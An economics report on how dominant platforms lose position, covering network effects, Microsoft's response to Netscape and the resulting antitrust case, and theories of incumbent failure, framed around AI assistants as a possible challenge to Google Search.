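# How dominant technology firms fare when a new platform arrives: Windows and the browser, Google Search and AI assistants

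## Platforms, layers and what it means to be displaced

In computing, a platform is a product on which other people build products, or through which they reach users. Software firms write programs for Microsoft's Windows, for example, and people choose Windows computers because of those programs. Google Search is a platform in a looser sense, since websites and advertisers use it to reach readers and customers. The incumbent, the firm that dominates a market when a new technology arrives, seldom loses to a slightly better copy of its own product. Trouble more often comes from a new kind of product that sits between the incumbent and its users. The web browser looked like such a product to Microsoft in the 1990s, and AI assistants now look like one to Google. These assistants are conversational programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answer questions and carry out tasks.

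How much a new product can harm an older one depends on what has kept users on the older product. It also depends on what counts as harm, because "displaced" can refer to several outcomes that need separate evidence.

### Platforms and their complements

An operating system manages a computer's processor, memory and disk on behalf of every other program. It becomes a platform by giving programmers code to build on. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* in the antitrust case against Microsoft, an operating system contains ready-made blocks of code for common jobs, such as displaying text, which applications reach through application programming interfaces (APIs). A programmer who writes a word processor for Windows can use this code and save a great deal of work, but the word processor then runs only on Windows until somebody adapts it, at some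 expense, to another system's interfaces.

Applications are complements of the operating system, meaning that they make it more valuable, as ink does a printer. Because few people want a platform without complements, its owner has to attract both users and developers. Rochet and Tirole (2002), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, argued that a successful platform must "get both sides of the market on board". Evans, Hagiu and Schmalensee (2006), in *Invisible Engines*, compare the problem to that of a singles club, which needs both men and women to turn up.

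Evans and Schmalensee also found that platform owners usually charge one side little and earn their money from the other. Apple and Microsoft charge developers very little for programming tools and make their money from users. Video game console makers have sometimes sold consoles for less than they cost to build and collected royalties from the firms that write the games. (Evans and Schmalensee had consulted for Microsoft in its antitrust cases, and the company paid for part of the writing. This matters more for their view of Microsoft than for prices anyone can look up.) Search works the same way, since people search for free and advertisers pay.

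A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) distinguishes direct network effects from indirect ones. Telephones have direct effects because each new subscriber is one more person to call. With indirect effects, new users help existing users only by attracting more and better complements. Operating systems depend mainly on indirect effects.

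Suppose developers write one new application for every 10,000 users a system gains, and each new application brings in 5,000 more users. If the system's owner wins a large contract that adds 100,000 users, developers write 10 applications, which bring in 50,000 users. Those users lead to 5 more applications and another 25,000 users, and each later round is half the size of the one before. The total gain is 20 applications and 200,000 users, twice as many users as the contract added directly. If *r* is the size of each round relative to the previous one, here 0.5, the total gain is the first gain divided by (1 − *r*). At *r* = 0.8, the total is five times the first gain. At *r* = 1, the rounds stop shrinking, and the system grows until there are no more people to win. Economists call this tipping. Expectations can also cause it. Klemperer notes that a network that looks likely to succeed will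 succeed for that reason.

The same arithmetic works against a newcomer. A rival system with 8,000 users has too few to justify even one application, so users wait for applications that developers won't write until there are more users. The court in the Microsoft case called this the applications barrier to entry, but found that small rivals can survive it. A system built for a special interest, such as editing video and sound, can live on a small set of applications and even turn a profit, but it cannot draw many people away from the leader.

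A newcomer can still get in by a less direct route. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, studied thirty years of the computer business and found that young platforms first served newly founded segments of the market and only later challenged the established platforms in neighboring segments. They called this indirect entry. In the example, a newcomer that finds its first 100,000 users where the incumbent has none can start its rounds without interference from the incumbent.

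Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that network effects are generally large, and they dispute the most famous supposed example, the survival of the QWERTY keyboard. Klemperer thinks their general doubt is probably a minority view. Even on his account, theory allows for markets that switch to a new technology too eagerly as well as markets that keep an old one too long, so knowing that a market has network effects is not enough to predict which way it will go.

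### What it costs to leave

People also stay with a product because leaving it is a nuisance. In Klemperer's definition, customers face a switching cost when they have made an investment specific to one seller that they would have to repeat with another. Examples include closing a bank account, learning a new software package and giving up the miles saved with one airline. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) distinguishes switching costs, which arise because customers want their own purchases to work together over time, from network effects, which arise because they want to be compatible with other people. A person who dislikes Windows may face both, since even after going through the trouble of switching she would find her colleagues and the best applications still on the old system.

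Switching operating systems takes a lot of money and effort. The court in the Microsoft case listed a new computer, new peripheral devices, new applications, the effort of learning the system, and the work of replacing files tied to the old programs. Switching search engines takes almost none, because the user only types a different address and reaches the same websites. People must therefore stay with a search engine mostly for other reasons, such as better results, habit, or the default, which is the product a device or program uses unless the user changes the setting. Users of an incumbent search engine can leave easily, but they can also try an assistant without leaving at all.

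Switching costs also give incumbents a reason to keep prices high. A firm that must charge old and new customers the same price can set a high price to profit from those who are locked in, or a low one to attract new customers. The more customers it already has, the more attractive the high price becomes. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect and points out that it protects an entrant who pursues only new customers.

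### The chain from device to website

Between a person and the thing she wants to find lies a series of products, often from different companies, each of which depends on the one beneath it. Each is a layer. In the simplest version the chain runs:

device → operating system → browser → search engine → website

The order of the layers matters because a layer closer to the user can hide the ones behind it. Middleware is software that runs on top of an operating system and offers developers its own set of APIs, and a browser is the usual example. The court in the Microsoft case reasoned that if middleware had enough applications to meet all of a user's needs, that user would stop caring how many other applications the underlying operating system could run. The user would still need an operating system to run the hardware, but would no longer be tied to that particular one.

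AI assistants are hard to place in the chain because they appear nearly everywhere along it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which set out the remedies in the government's search case against Google, cites evidence of them at every level from the phone's power button to the open web.

| Layer | What it does for the user | Examples | How an assistant appears there |
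|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Provides the screen, keys and microphone | Phone, laptop | A long press of the power button opens it |
| Operating system | Runs the hardware and the applications | Windows, Android | It comes preloaded and responds to a spoken phrase |
| Browser | Fetches and displays web pages | Chrome, Edge | The browser has an assistant built in |
| Search engine | Finds and ranks pages | Google Search, Bing | A generated summary sits above the links |
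| Website | Holds the article, shop or service | A newspaper, an airline | The assistant has a site of its own |

An assistant can also be an ordinary phone app. The user taps its icon and skips the middle of the chain, the browser and the results page.

A search engine has been the usual gateway to the web, the layer where most people begin looking for information and which determines where they go next. It keeps an index, a catalogue of web pages, and responds to a query by retrieving the pages that fit and ranking them. In conventional search, the user then picks from a page of links and advertisements. The search engine owns almost none of the content people are looking for. Its power comes from the ranking, because websites near the top receive visits, known as referrals, while those far down receive hardly any. Advertisers pay to appear near the top for the same reason. The browser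 is usually open before the search begins, but it is a weaker gateway because it takes people where they have already decided to go.

An AI assistant is built on a large language model, a program that calculates which short piece of text is most likely to follow the text so far. Developers first train the model on huge amounts of writing, mostly from public web pages, and then on narrower material to make it good at particular tasks, such as answering questions or writing computer code. The model can then answer a question directly, without a page of links. However, its knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and it sometimes produces plausible but false statements. The common remedy is grounding, in which the assistant turns the user's question into one or more search queries, sends them to a search engine and writes its answer from the results, often with links.

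An assistant that grounds its answers in search results relates to the search engine roughly as middleware does to an operating system. It depends on the layer below and hides that layer from the user. Assistant makers want to go further. An OpenAI executive testified in the Google case that the company is working toward a "super assistant" that could help with any task, such as buying shoes, where it would find the options and complete the purchase. The user would then see neither the results page nor the shop's website, though the purchase would still depend on someone to fulfil the order.

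### Three meanings of "displaced"

An incumbent can lose its users, its position as the place where users start, or its profit. These losses can happen separately and in any order, so this report uses three tests of displacement: use, gateway and profit. The same tests apply to both Windows and Google Search.

The use test is whether people leave the product. The obvious measure is the number of active users, or the queries or hours per user. The newcomer's user count is not a substitute, because people can take up an assistant and go on searching as before. Market share can also mislead, because a product's share can fall while its use rises if the market is growing faster. The best evidence comes from following the same people over time and comparing those who took up the new product with similar people who did not, which gives some idea of what the adopters would otherwise have done. Even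 a flat count can hide a loss if use would have grown without the newcomer.

A product passes the gateway test if people still start with it. It can fail even if it keeps all its users. For example, someone who used to type one query into a search engine may now ask an assistant, which sends three queries to the same engine on her behalf. The engine's traffic from her has tripled, but she doesn't see its page, its ranking or its advertisements. The engine would appear to be succeeding if judged by query volume alone. Better measures are which product people open first when they have a question, and what share of a search engine's queries come from people rather than other software. For an operating system, the nearest equivalents are the share of computer time people spend in a browser and which platform developers write for first.

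The profit test concerns who earns the money when usage holds steady. It compares monetisation, the revenue a service earns from its use, with the cost of providing the service. Suppose a service handles 100 queries, earns 10 cents on each and spends 4 cents on each, for a profit of $6.00. Later it handles 110 queries, earns 8 cents on each and spends 5. Usage has grown by a tenth, but profit has fallen to $3.30. It's worth checking whether the difference went to users as a better or cheaper service, to rivals, or to another layer of the chain, for instance through higher payments to the browser or phone maker that sends the users. An incumbent can also fail in a milder way, when its profit keeps rising but nearly all the industry's new profit goes to firms at other layers. Its accounts will look healthy, so this shows up only in a comparison across the whole chain.

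Profit is a poor early warning of displacement. When new customers start going elsewhere, a firm with many settled customers has a reason to raise prices on them (the fat-cat effect). Losing new customers may therefore increase the firm's revenue for a while, even as it shrinks the firm's market.

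## How the browser threatened Windows, and how Microsoft responded

Netscape released its web browser, Navigator, in December 1994. The company sold no operating system, and its browser ran well on Windows. But within six months Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman and chief executive, was warning his managers about Netscape, and Microsoft spent the next three years taking the browser business away from it. In May 1998 the U.S. government and 20 states sued Microsoft under the antitrust laws. The case, *United States v. Microsoft*, left an unusually detailed record because the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, issued 412 numbered findings of fact in November 1999. The findings are one judge's reading of the evidence, and Microsoft's economists dispute much of it.

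### Why direct attacks on Windows failed

By the mid-1990s the applications barrier to entry had already kept out stronger companies than Netscape. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Windows and its predecessor had held more than 90% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs in every year of the previous decade. IBM made the most expensive attempt to break in, introducing OS/2 Warp in late 1994 and spending tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers. At its peak OS/2 Warp had a tenth of the market and ran about 2,500 applications, while Windows supported more than 70,000. IBM stopped pursuing developers in 1996 but kept selling OS/2 Warp to banks and similar customers, at about two and a half times the price of Windows 98.

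IBM also tried to copy the Windows APIs so that Windows programs would run unchanged on OS/2. It failed because Microsoft kept adding new interfaces while IBM was still copying the old ones. Apple's Macintosh had more than 12,000 applications, but that was still too few to make Microsoft worry about price competition.

PC makers had little choice but to install Windows. In 1995 IBM calculated that its PC business would lose between 70% and 90% of its sales volume if it left Windows 95 off its machines, even though IBM owned a competing operating system. Microsoft didn't look at rivals' prices when it priced Windows 98. Schmalensee (2002), who had testified for Microsoft as its economic expert, accepted in *Lessons from the Microsoft Case* that Windows had monopoly power as economists conventionally define it. He objected to applying that definition to software, where he thought leaders are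 displaced by new kinds of products and seldom by cheaper copies.

### How a browser could get around the barrier

A browser could spread without replacing Windows on anyone's computer. Few people want two operating systems on one machine, but a browser makes a Windows PC more useful, so Netscape could offer Navigator to Windows users as a complement. Navigator could also act as middleware because it had its own APIs. Netscape had adapted it to more than fifteen operating systems, and a program that relied only on Navigator's APIs would run on all of them with no further work.

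A made-up example shows why this mattered to developers. Suppose 1% of the users of any operating system will buy a certain program, and the developer earns $20 on each copy. A rival system with 5 million users would bring in $1 million. If adapting the program to that system costs $1.5 million, the developer won't do it. If the program runs inside a browser that exists on both systems, adapting it costs nothing, so the developer can sell to the rival's users and keep the extra $1 million. If thousands of developers did the same, a buyer could pick a Macintosh, or an operating system from a new company, without giving up much software. Microsoft would then have to compete on the price and quality of Windows itself.

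Netscape could therefore threaten Windows without having its own operating system, because its success would have let other firms' operating systems compete with Windows, whether or not Netscape cared about them.

Java, which the computer maker Sun Microsystems announced in May 1995, also promised to let the same program run on different operating systems. Sun's slogan was "write once, run anywhere." A program called a compiler translates Java code into an intermediate form, bytecode. On the user's computer, another program, the Java virtual machine, translates the bytecode into instructions for that computer's operating system. Sun also supplied class libraries, ready-made Java code with its own APIs. A program that used only those libraries would run on any computer with a Java virtual machine.

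Sun still had to get its Java software onto Windows PCs, and it could hardly count on Microsoft to help. In May 1995, Netscape agreed to include Java with every copy of Navigator, and Navigator quickly became the main way Java reached Windows users. This gave Microsoft another reason to worry about Navigator's popularity.

The browser's threat to Windows lay mostly in the future. Windows 98 offered nearly 10,000 APIs, while Navigator and the Java libraries together offered fewer than 1,000. Nobody could yet write a full word processor for the browser and expect to make money from it. But people at Microsoft were thinking about what the browser could become. In its proposed findings, the U.S. Department of Justice quoted an internal Microsoft document that called Netscape's platform the most successful of its kind so far and warned that its APIs could become "the most important API's in the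 future."

### Microsoft's response

Microsoft did not see Netscape as a rival at first, partly because Netscape's chairman, Jim Clark, told a Microsoft executive in late December 1994 that the company would concentrate on server software and did not intend to succeed at Microsoft's expense. Navigator's popularity soon made his assurance hard to rely on. In late May 1995 Gates sent his executives a memo titled "The Internet Tidal Wave." He described Netscape as a new competitor "born" on the internet and wrote that it was moving the key APIs into its own software to "commoditize the underlying operating system," meaning that one operating system would become as good as another.

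Microsoft first tried persuasion. According to the court's findings, Microsoft executives met Netscape's new chief executive, James Barksdale, on June 2, 1995. They suggested that Netscape use Windows's own internet APIs in Navigator for Windows 95 and distinguish the browser with "value-added" software on top. They did not mention that such software gives other developers little to build on. Barksdale told them that the browser was an important part of Netscape's strategy.

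That summer Microsoft released its own browser, Internet Explorer. It charged nothing for the browser, included it with Windows, and let other firms distribute it without a fee. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta point out in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* that Microsoft gave it away even for Macintosh and Unix computers. An extra copy of a browser costs almost nothing to make, but Netscape needed income from Navigator to recover its development costs, while Microsoft could recover its own through Windows.

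Microsoft's managers doubted that a good free browser would be enough. The court found that Navigator already had a very large number of users and that the public saw it as nearly synonymous with the web (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006). Microsoft therefore focused on the channels through which people first got a browser, chiefly new PCs and internet access providers.

PC makers had to license Windows to stay in business, and Microsoft used the licenses to stop them from removing the prominent ways of opening Internet Explorer and to limit how far they could feature Navigator. It also put browsing code in the same files as code for other Windows functions, so PC makers could not delete one without damaging the other. Among the five largest PC makers, Gateway and IBM, which had resisted Microsoft, paid more for Windows than the more cooperative Compaq, Dell and Hewlett-Packard.

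Access providers sold people their connection to the internet, usually with a package of software that included a browser. The most valuable partner was America Online (AOL), which needed a browser for its own subscriber software. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Negotiating Lessons From the Browser Wars* reports that AOL strongly preferred Navigator and disliked Microsoft. By early 1996, consumers and businesses had downloaded 10 to 12 million copies of Navigator, and Netscape looked like the natural partner. But Microsoft won the deal by offering AOL's software a place on the Windows desktop, which Netscape did not control. In return, AOL built its software around Internet Explorer and accepted limits on distributing Navigator. Microsoft made similar deals with other access providers.

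*An Analysis of the Government's Economic Case in U.S. v. Microsoft* (Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee, 2001), a study that Microsoft paid for, dates the rise of Internet Explorer to the release of version 3 in August 1996. People had hardly used the browser before then. That November, AOL began putting Internet Explorer's components in its subscriber software.

Microsoft also built its own fast Java virtual machine for Windows, but made it as hard as it could to move Java programs written for that version to other systems. The court concluded that Microsoft might have built a fast virtual machine anyway, but would not have obstructed portability if it had not been protecting the applications barrier (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006). Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson have studied the conflict these choices caused inside Microsoft.

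### The shares, and how people measured them

The court's findings on browser usage draw on several counts that measure slightly different things. The table lists these counts with a later figure from Microsoft's side.

| Date | Navigator | Internet Explorer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | above 80% | about 5% | Estimates Microsoft used |
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% | AdKnowledge count |
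| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | Estimates Microsoft used |
| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | AdKnowledge count |
| November 1999 | below 50% | above 50% | The court's conclusion |
| June 2000 | about 30% | just under 70% | Evans and colleagues |

AdKnowledge, a company that delivered advertisements to websites, recorded on one day each month how often its advertisements appeared on users' screens and which browser had fetched each page. The method missed some AOL users because AOL kept copies of pages on its own computers and served those copies when a subscriber returned to a page. AOL subscribers mostly used Internet Explorer, so the count understated Microsoft's share. The court put the error at around five percent by the third quarter of 1998. A separate weekly count of visitors to an engineering website at the University of Illinois gave almost the same shares as AdKnowledge's.

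Microsoft preferred telephone surveys by Market Decisions Corporation to AdKnowledge's data, in which Navigator's share fell from 75% to 56% between the first and third quarters of 1997. In the surveys, Navigator stayed at 55% or 56% throughout, and Internet Explorer took its new users from minor browsers. If the surveys were right, Microsoft had not been taking users from Netscape in those months. At trial, Judge Jackson gave the surveys no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions and Microsoft's own executives still believed that Navigator had once held more than 80%.

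The sources disagree partly because they classify AOL differently. Until late 1996, AOL subscribers used a browser that was neither Netscape's nor Microsoft's. Evans and colleagues report that surveys put Navigator's share at 75% to 79% for most of 1996 if subscribers to online services are excluded, and lower if they are included. Including them therefore means Netscape starts with a lower share and has less of it to lose. The research firm IDC counted AOL separately. In September 1998 it still had Netscape in the lead, though down nine points in six months, according to InternetNews' *Netscape Leading, But Losing Shares in U.S. Browser Market* (1998). These sources all agree that Internet Explorer was gaining quickly by then.

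Microsoft also tracked each browser's share of new use. According to its data for the last six months of 1997, 57% of new browser users chose Internet Explorer and 39% chose Navigator. Developers care about this figure because they're deciding what to write for next year's users. If a browser has half of all use but only 30% of new use, its overall share drifts toward 30%.

### Why Netscape's lead did not protect it

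Network effects should have helped Netscape, which had most of the users, because websites and developers had reason to favor the browser most people used. Bresnahan and Yin (2009), in *Standard setting in markets*, use the theory of network effects to explain why Netscape lost its lead anyway. Markets with network effects do tend to settle on one product, but how secure an early lead is depends on how fast demand is growing and how the product reaches new users.

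A browser can lose its dominance without losing any users if enough newcomers choose a rival. Let *s* be its present share, *n* its share among newcomers, and *g* the number of newcomers for each existing user. If nobody switches, its new share is (*s* + *gn*) / (1 + *g*). Suppose Navigator has an 80% share, two people come online for every existing user, and 39% of the newcomers use Navigator, as in Microsoft's figures for late 1997. Navigator's share falls to (0.80 + 2 × 0.39) / 3, or about 53%, even though its number of users almost doubles.

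Microsoft could also win over existing Navigator users when they replaced their PCs. The new PC came with Internet Explorer, so they had to get Navigator again to keep using it. Inertia, which had kept them on Navigator, could now lead them to stay with Internet Explorer.

In *Economic and Technical Drivers of Technology Choices*, Bresnahan and Yin (2005) used a new data set to compare the effect of distributing browsers with new PCs against the effect of technical improvements. Distribution had the larger effect on both whether people moved to the newest version of a browser and which brand they used. Bresnahan explained why at a conference summarized in the Chicago Fed's *The Economics of Standards* (2004). Most people were "rationally ignorant" about browsers, he said, and used the one that came with the computer.

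Bresnahan, Landvoigt and Yin (2011), in a preliminary draft titled *Information Acquisition and Consumer Choice*, considered three explanations for why people might not switch browsers when another was a download away. Downloading was a nuisance, the browsers were too alike, or people did not know what else was available and finding out took time. They modeled a consumer who first decides whether to look into new products and then chooses among the ones she knows. Their survey data let them compare people's answers about their browsers with the facts and so measure who was poorly informed. The time it took to find out about new products mattered far more than the other two explanations. They tested this on upgrades between versions of the same brand, so it is only indirect evidence about the choice between Netscape and Microsoft. It does fit the events of 1998, when Netscape made its browser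 free and continued to lose share.

According to the Dutch trade paper Computable, the Georgia Institute of Technology's eighth web survey found that bundling with access providers' starter packages won Internet Explorer the most new users, followed by preinstalled operating systems. This makes the AOL deal look at least as important as the Windows desktop, although the two worked together, since AOL wanted a place on the desktop.

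Browser quality also mattered. Judge Jackson found that the shares would probably not have shifted as they did if Microsoft had not improved Internet Explorer so much that, by late 1996, the average user could not tell it from Netscape Navigator. But Internet Explorer's gains accelerated with version 3, months before version 4 became the first to win a significant number of head-to-head reviews. In a February 1998 presentation, Microsoft reported that many customers saw the browsers as equals, with "no strong reason to switch."

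### What the courts decided

In April 2000 Judge Jackson ruled that Microsoft had broken the law in three ways. It had maintained its operating system monopoly through its actions against Navigator and Java, tried to monopolize the browser market, and tied its browser to Windows, forcing customers who wanted Windows to take the browser too. He rejected a fourth claim, that Microsoft's contracts had shut Netscape out of distribution altogether. In June he ordered Microsoft to split into two companies.

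In June 2001 the appeals court upheld the central ruling, on monopoly maintenance, but substantially shortened the list of illegal acts. The list still included most of the license restrictions on PC makers, the mixing of browser code with Windows code, and the exclusive deals with access providers. It no longer included developing Internet Explorer at great expense and giving it away. The judges threw out the claim about the browser market. They also held that Jackson had used the wrong standard for tying and gave the government a chance to prove that claim again, but the government declined. They vacated the order to break up the company.

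Microsoft then settled with the federal government and nine of the states. According to Schmalensee, the settlement restricted Microsoft's contracts, made it disclose some of its intellectual property and limited how it could design its products. PC makers and users could hide the Internet Explorer icons and choose another default browser, though the code stayed in Windows. Microsoft could not retaliate against PC makers that promoted rival software, and it had to publish the interfaces its own middleware used. Nine other states and the District of Columbia wanted much more, including several versions of Windows at prices set by formula, and a judge was still hearing their case in March 2002.

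### Did Microsoft kill a rival, or win a contest?

The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its proposed findings that Microsoft only had to prevent any single rival from holding a share large enough to become a platform, not take over the browser market itself. By this account, Navigator's fall from 80% to 50% was already enough, because developers could no longer reach nearly everybody by writing for one browser. Judge Jackson agreed that Microsoft had "forestalled a serious potential threat" to the applications barrier.

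Schmalensee and his co-authors describe the same events as ordinary competition in an unusual kind of industry. Evans and Schmalensee (2002), in *Some Economic Aspects of Antitrust Analysis in Dynamically Competitive Industries*, argue that software firms compete mainly by racing to produce the next leading product, and less on price within a market. A leader may hold 90% of a market and still be insecure. They note that IBM, the most valuable company in the United States in 1970 and 1985, ranked eighteenth in 2000. They think the usual tests for unfair competition fail in such industries. Schmalensee imagines an established firm and an entrant racing to build the next graphics program, where only one can become the standard. Each firm can profit from its spending only if the other fails, so a test based on whether the spending would have been profitable had the rival survived would condemn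 whichever firm won.

Schmalensee also defends the bundling. Programs routinely absorb products that people used to buy separately, as word processors did with spelling checkers. Windows used Internet Explorer's code to display its own help files, and users remained free to run another browser. Marc Andreessen, one of Netscape's founders, had repeatedly announced that the company would turn its browser into a platform to compete with Windows, which in Schmalensee's view left Microsoft little choice but to compete hard.

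Much of this argument is persuasive about the free browser, and the appeals court took a similar view, but it is less persuasive about the contracts. Schmalensee writes that real relief would be warranted if a firm used its monopoly to stop competitors distributing their products, but says the trial court cleared Microsoft of this. The court did reject the claim that Microsoft had completely excluded Navigator, since anyone could still download it, but it also found that Microsoft had pushed Navigator out of the most important distribution channels. If Bresnahan and Yin are right about how people chose browsers, having Navigator available for download was worth much less to Netscape than having it preinstalled on new PCs.

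Both sides can also use the argument about innovation. Schmalensee complains that the court treated web software as too speculative to limit Microsoft's power over prices, yet serious enough that suppressing it was illegal. The two findings are compatible, because a product that is years from giving customers an alternative cannot hold down prices today but may still be the most likely source of an alternative later. Jackson and Schmalensee both held that software leaders usually lose their position to new categories of product. If so, interfering with a new category does more harm than it would in an industry where rivals can also compete on price.

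Microsoft's side has a stronger case about what would have happened without its illegal conduct. Navigator and Java were a long way from supporting full applications, and nobody showed that they would eventually have done so. Nor has anyone measured how much of Navigator's decline came from the illegal contracts and how much from Microsoft lawfully giving away a comparable browser with every PC. Bresnahan and Yin's finding about distribution covers both causes. Consumers also gained from the contest. The journalist Rachel Chalmers reported in 1999 that Jackson acknowledged it had spurred Netscape to improve Navigator and had lowered the cost of browsing software. He thought the wider harm to competition outweighed these benefits.

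### The market in 2001

Microsoft had won on the desktop. Internet Explorer already had almost 70% of browser use when the trial court issued its final judgment in June 2000. The court had predicted that it would pass 60% by January 2001. AOL had bought Netscape in 1999, but its subscriber software still used Microsoft's browser components. Windows held at least 95% of its market when the judge wrote his findings. Be, a small maker of a rival operating system, sold its assets to the handheld computer company Palm in November 2001.

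Microsoft made the browser most people used, but it controlled much less of the software on web servers, where a good deal of the industry's later growth took place. According to Evans and Schmalensee, Apache, a free program that sends web pages to browsers, accounted for 60% of web server installations, and the free Linux operating system accounted for about a quarter of new server installations.

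## Why a strong incumbent can see the threat and still answer it badly

In April 1994, eight months before Netscape released Navigator, Microsoft employees proposed building a web browser. Senior managers decided against it but changed their minds a year later, and Microsoft went on to win the browser market. Senior managers then put the browser group under the managers of Windows, who let much of its work lapse. In *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012) compare this history with IBM's experience with the personal computer. They regard both companies as extremely well managed and ask why each retreated from a market where it had done well.

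There are three main explanations for why incumbents respond badly to threats they can see. The first is about incentives. A new product is worth less to a firm that already has a profitable one, because it takes some sales from the old product (cannibalisation). The second, Clayton Christensen's theory of disruption, is that good firms listen to their best customers, who don't want the new product at first. The third, from Bresnahan and colleagues, is diseconomies of scope, the extra cost of running two businesses in one firm when they must share an asset that each needs in a different form.

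### What the incumbent stands to lose

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared the value of a cost-cutting invention to a monopolist with its value to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. If the invention cuts costs enough, the inventor can collect royalties equal to the profit a monopolist would earn with the new method, *P′*. The monopolist was already earning *P* with the old method, so it gains only *P′* − *P*. Arrow showed that the monopolist also gains less than the inventor from small improvements. Economists call this the replacement effect because the monopolist's new profit replaces its old one.

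Suppose an old product earns 100 a year and a new one would earn 120. An incumbent that expects no rivals gains 20 by introducing the new product. A newcomer that could take the whole market would gain 120, so it would pay for research that the incumbent would rightly think too expensive.

Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent anything in its market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, which Gilbert describes in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), an incumbent and a rival bid for the patent on the new product. Suppose the incumbent would earn 120 as the only seller, but if the rival won the patent, competition would leave the incumbent 30 and the rival 50. Winning is then worth 90 to the incumbent and 50 to the rival. The incumbent will outbid the rival because a single seller earns more than the 80 that two competing sellers earn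 together. If the new product were so good that it made the old one worthless, a winning rival would earn the full 120, and both firms would have the same stake.

The prediction that a threatened incumbent should be the keenest innovator in the market assumes that the highest bidder always gets the patent and that the patent blocks every other way in. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, treated success as uncertain and found that the incumbent would patent the innovation "less often than not." Her result holds when the innovation largely displaces the old product. The incumbent keeps collecting its old profit until somebody succeeds, so it has less reason to hurry than a challenger.

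In this example, the incumbent's incentive to invest depends heavily on its managers' estimate of the threat. Let *q* be their estimate of the probability that the rival succeeds if the incumbent does nothing. The incumbent then expects 100 − 70*q* from waiting. If investing guarantees that it reaches the market first, its stake in investing is 20 + 70*q*. At *q* = 0.1 the stake is only 27, and it exceeds the rival's stake of 50 only when *q* is above about 0.43. An incumbent that underestimates its rival will therefore invest too little, even if it calculates correctly.

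Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, uses a similar idea to reconcile Arrow with Joseph Schumpeter, who credited large firms with much of economic progress. Shapiro argues that firms innovate when sales are contestable, meaning that sales shift to whichever firm offers customers more. A firm that will keep its sales anyway has little reason to innovate. Nault and Vandenbosch (2000) conclude from their earlier work that an incumbent facing entry should launch its new product sooner than it otherwise would, even if it loses money at the margin.

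### Products that improve from below

Christensen developed his theory from the history of disk drives. According to *The Innovator's Dilemma* (Christensen, 1997), the leading makers in the late 1970s sold drives with 14-inch disks to mainframe manufacturers, who wanted capacities of 300 megabytes or more. New firms brought out 8-inch drives, which held only 10 to 40 megabytes, too little for a mainframe, but were small enough for minicomputers. These drives improved faster than mainframe makers' needs grew, and by the mid-1980s they were good enough for some mainframes. Two-thirds of the 14-inch makers never introduced an 8-inch model, and all the 14-inch makers eventually left the industry.

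A disruptive product in Christensen's sense starts out worse by the standards of the incumbent's best customers. It sells to other buyers, who value something else about it, such as its size or price. The incumbent keeps improving its product past what most customers need, and when the newcomer's product becomes good enough for those customers, they switch. Each step the incumbent took looked sensible because it was giving its most profitable customers what they asked for.

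Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory on 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had cited as examples. For MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, they asked 79 experts on those industries whether each case showed four elements of the theory. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015), by the economist Joshua Gans, gives the counts:

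| Element of the theory | Cases showing it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but did not | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered because of the disruption | 48 |

Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory* reports that only nine percent of Christensen's cases, about seven, matched his theory. Incumbents did often fail to use abilities they had. But the distinctive part of his explanation, that incumbents overshoot their customers' needs, fit fewer than a quarter of the cases. Christensen had picked the cases himself, and King noted in a later essay for EIX that this choice favored the theory. King also pointed out that Christensen had come to call the iPhone disruptive after all, but to personal computers and not to other phones. If Christensen can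 change which product was disrupted after the fact, the theory is not much help for prediction.

Disk drives also provide a test of the incentive account. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013), a draft of an article published in 2017, used data on drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to separate three influences on when firms adopted a new kind of drive: cannibalisation, the wish to get in before rivals, and the difference in costs between incumbents and entrants. Incumbents had lower costs than entrants and strong reasons to move first, yet they moved later. Cannibalisation explained at least 51% of the gap in timing. The estimate depends on Igami's model of how the firms competed, but it makes lack of ability an unlikely reason for the delay. Up to half of the gap may be due to other causes, possibly including the one Christensen proposed.

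The wish to preempt rivals did not prevail, perhaps because the industry had many incumbents. One firm among many cannot protect the old market by adopting the new product, because the others or an entrant will adopt it anyway. Gilbert reports John Vickers's related 1985 finding that preemption can fail when several firms share the old market.

### Assets that a firm cannot divide

A firm has economies of scope when it can run two businesses more cheaply than two separate firms could, usually because both businesses use the same asset. Coca-Cola puts its brand on many drinks, and Unilever sells tea and deodorant through the same distribution channel. When two businesses need different assets, the firm can usually build a second set. General Electric, for example, ran locomotive and financial services businesses that had almost nothing in common.

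Bresnahan and colleagues study assets that a firm cannot duplicate in this way. An asset is *necessarily shared* if it belongs to the whole firm however carefully managers separate the divisions. One of their examples is a credit rating. When one small unit brought down the insurer AIG, its healthy divisions could not borrow either. Another is reputation, which is the important one for computer companies. IBM could give its personal computer division its own offices, suppliers and rules, but the machines still carried IBM's name. No reorganization short of selling the new business solves the problem.

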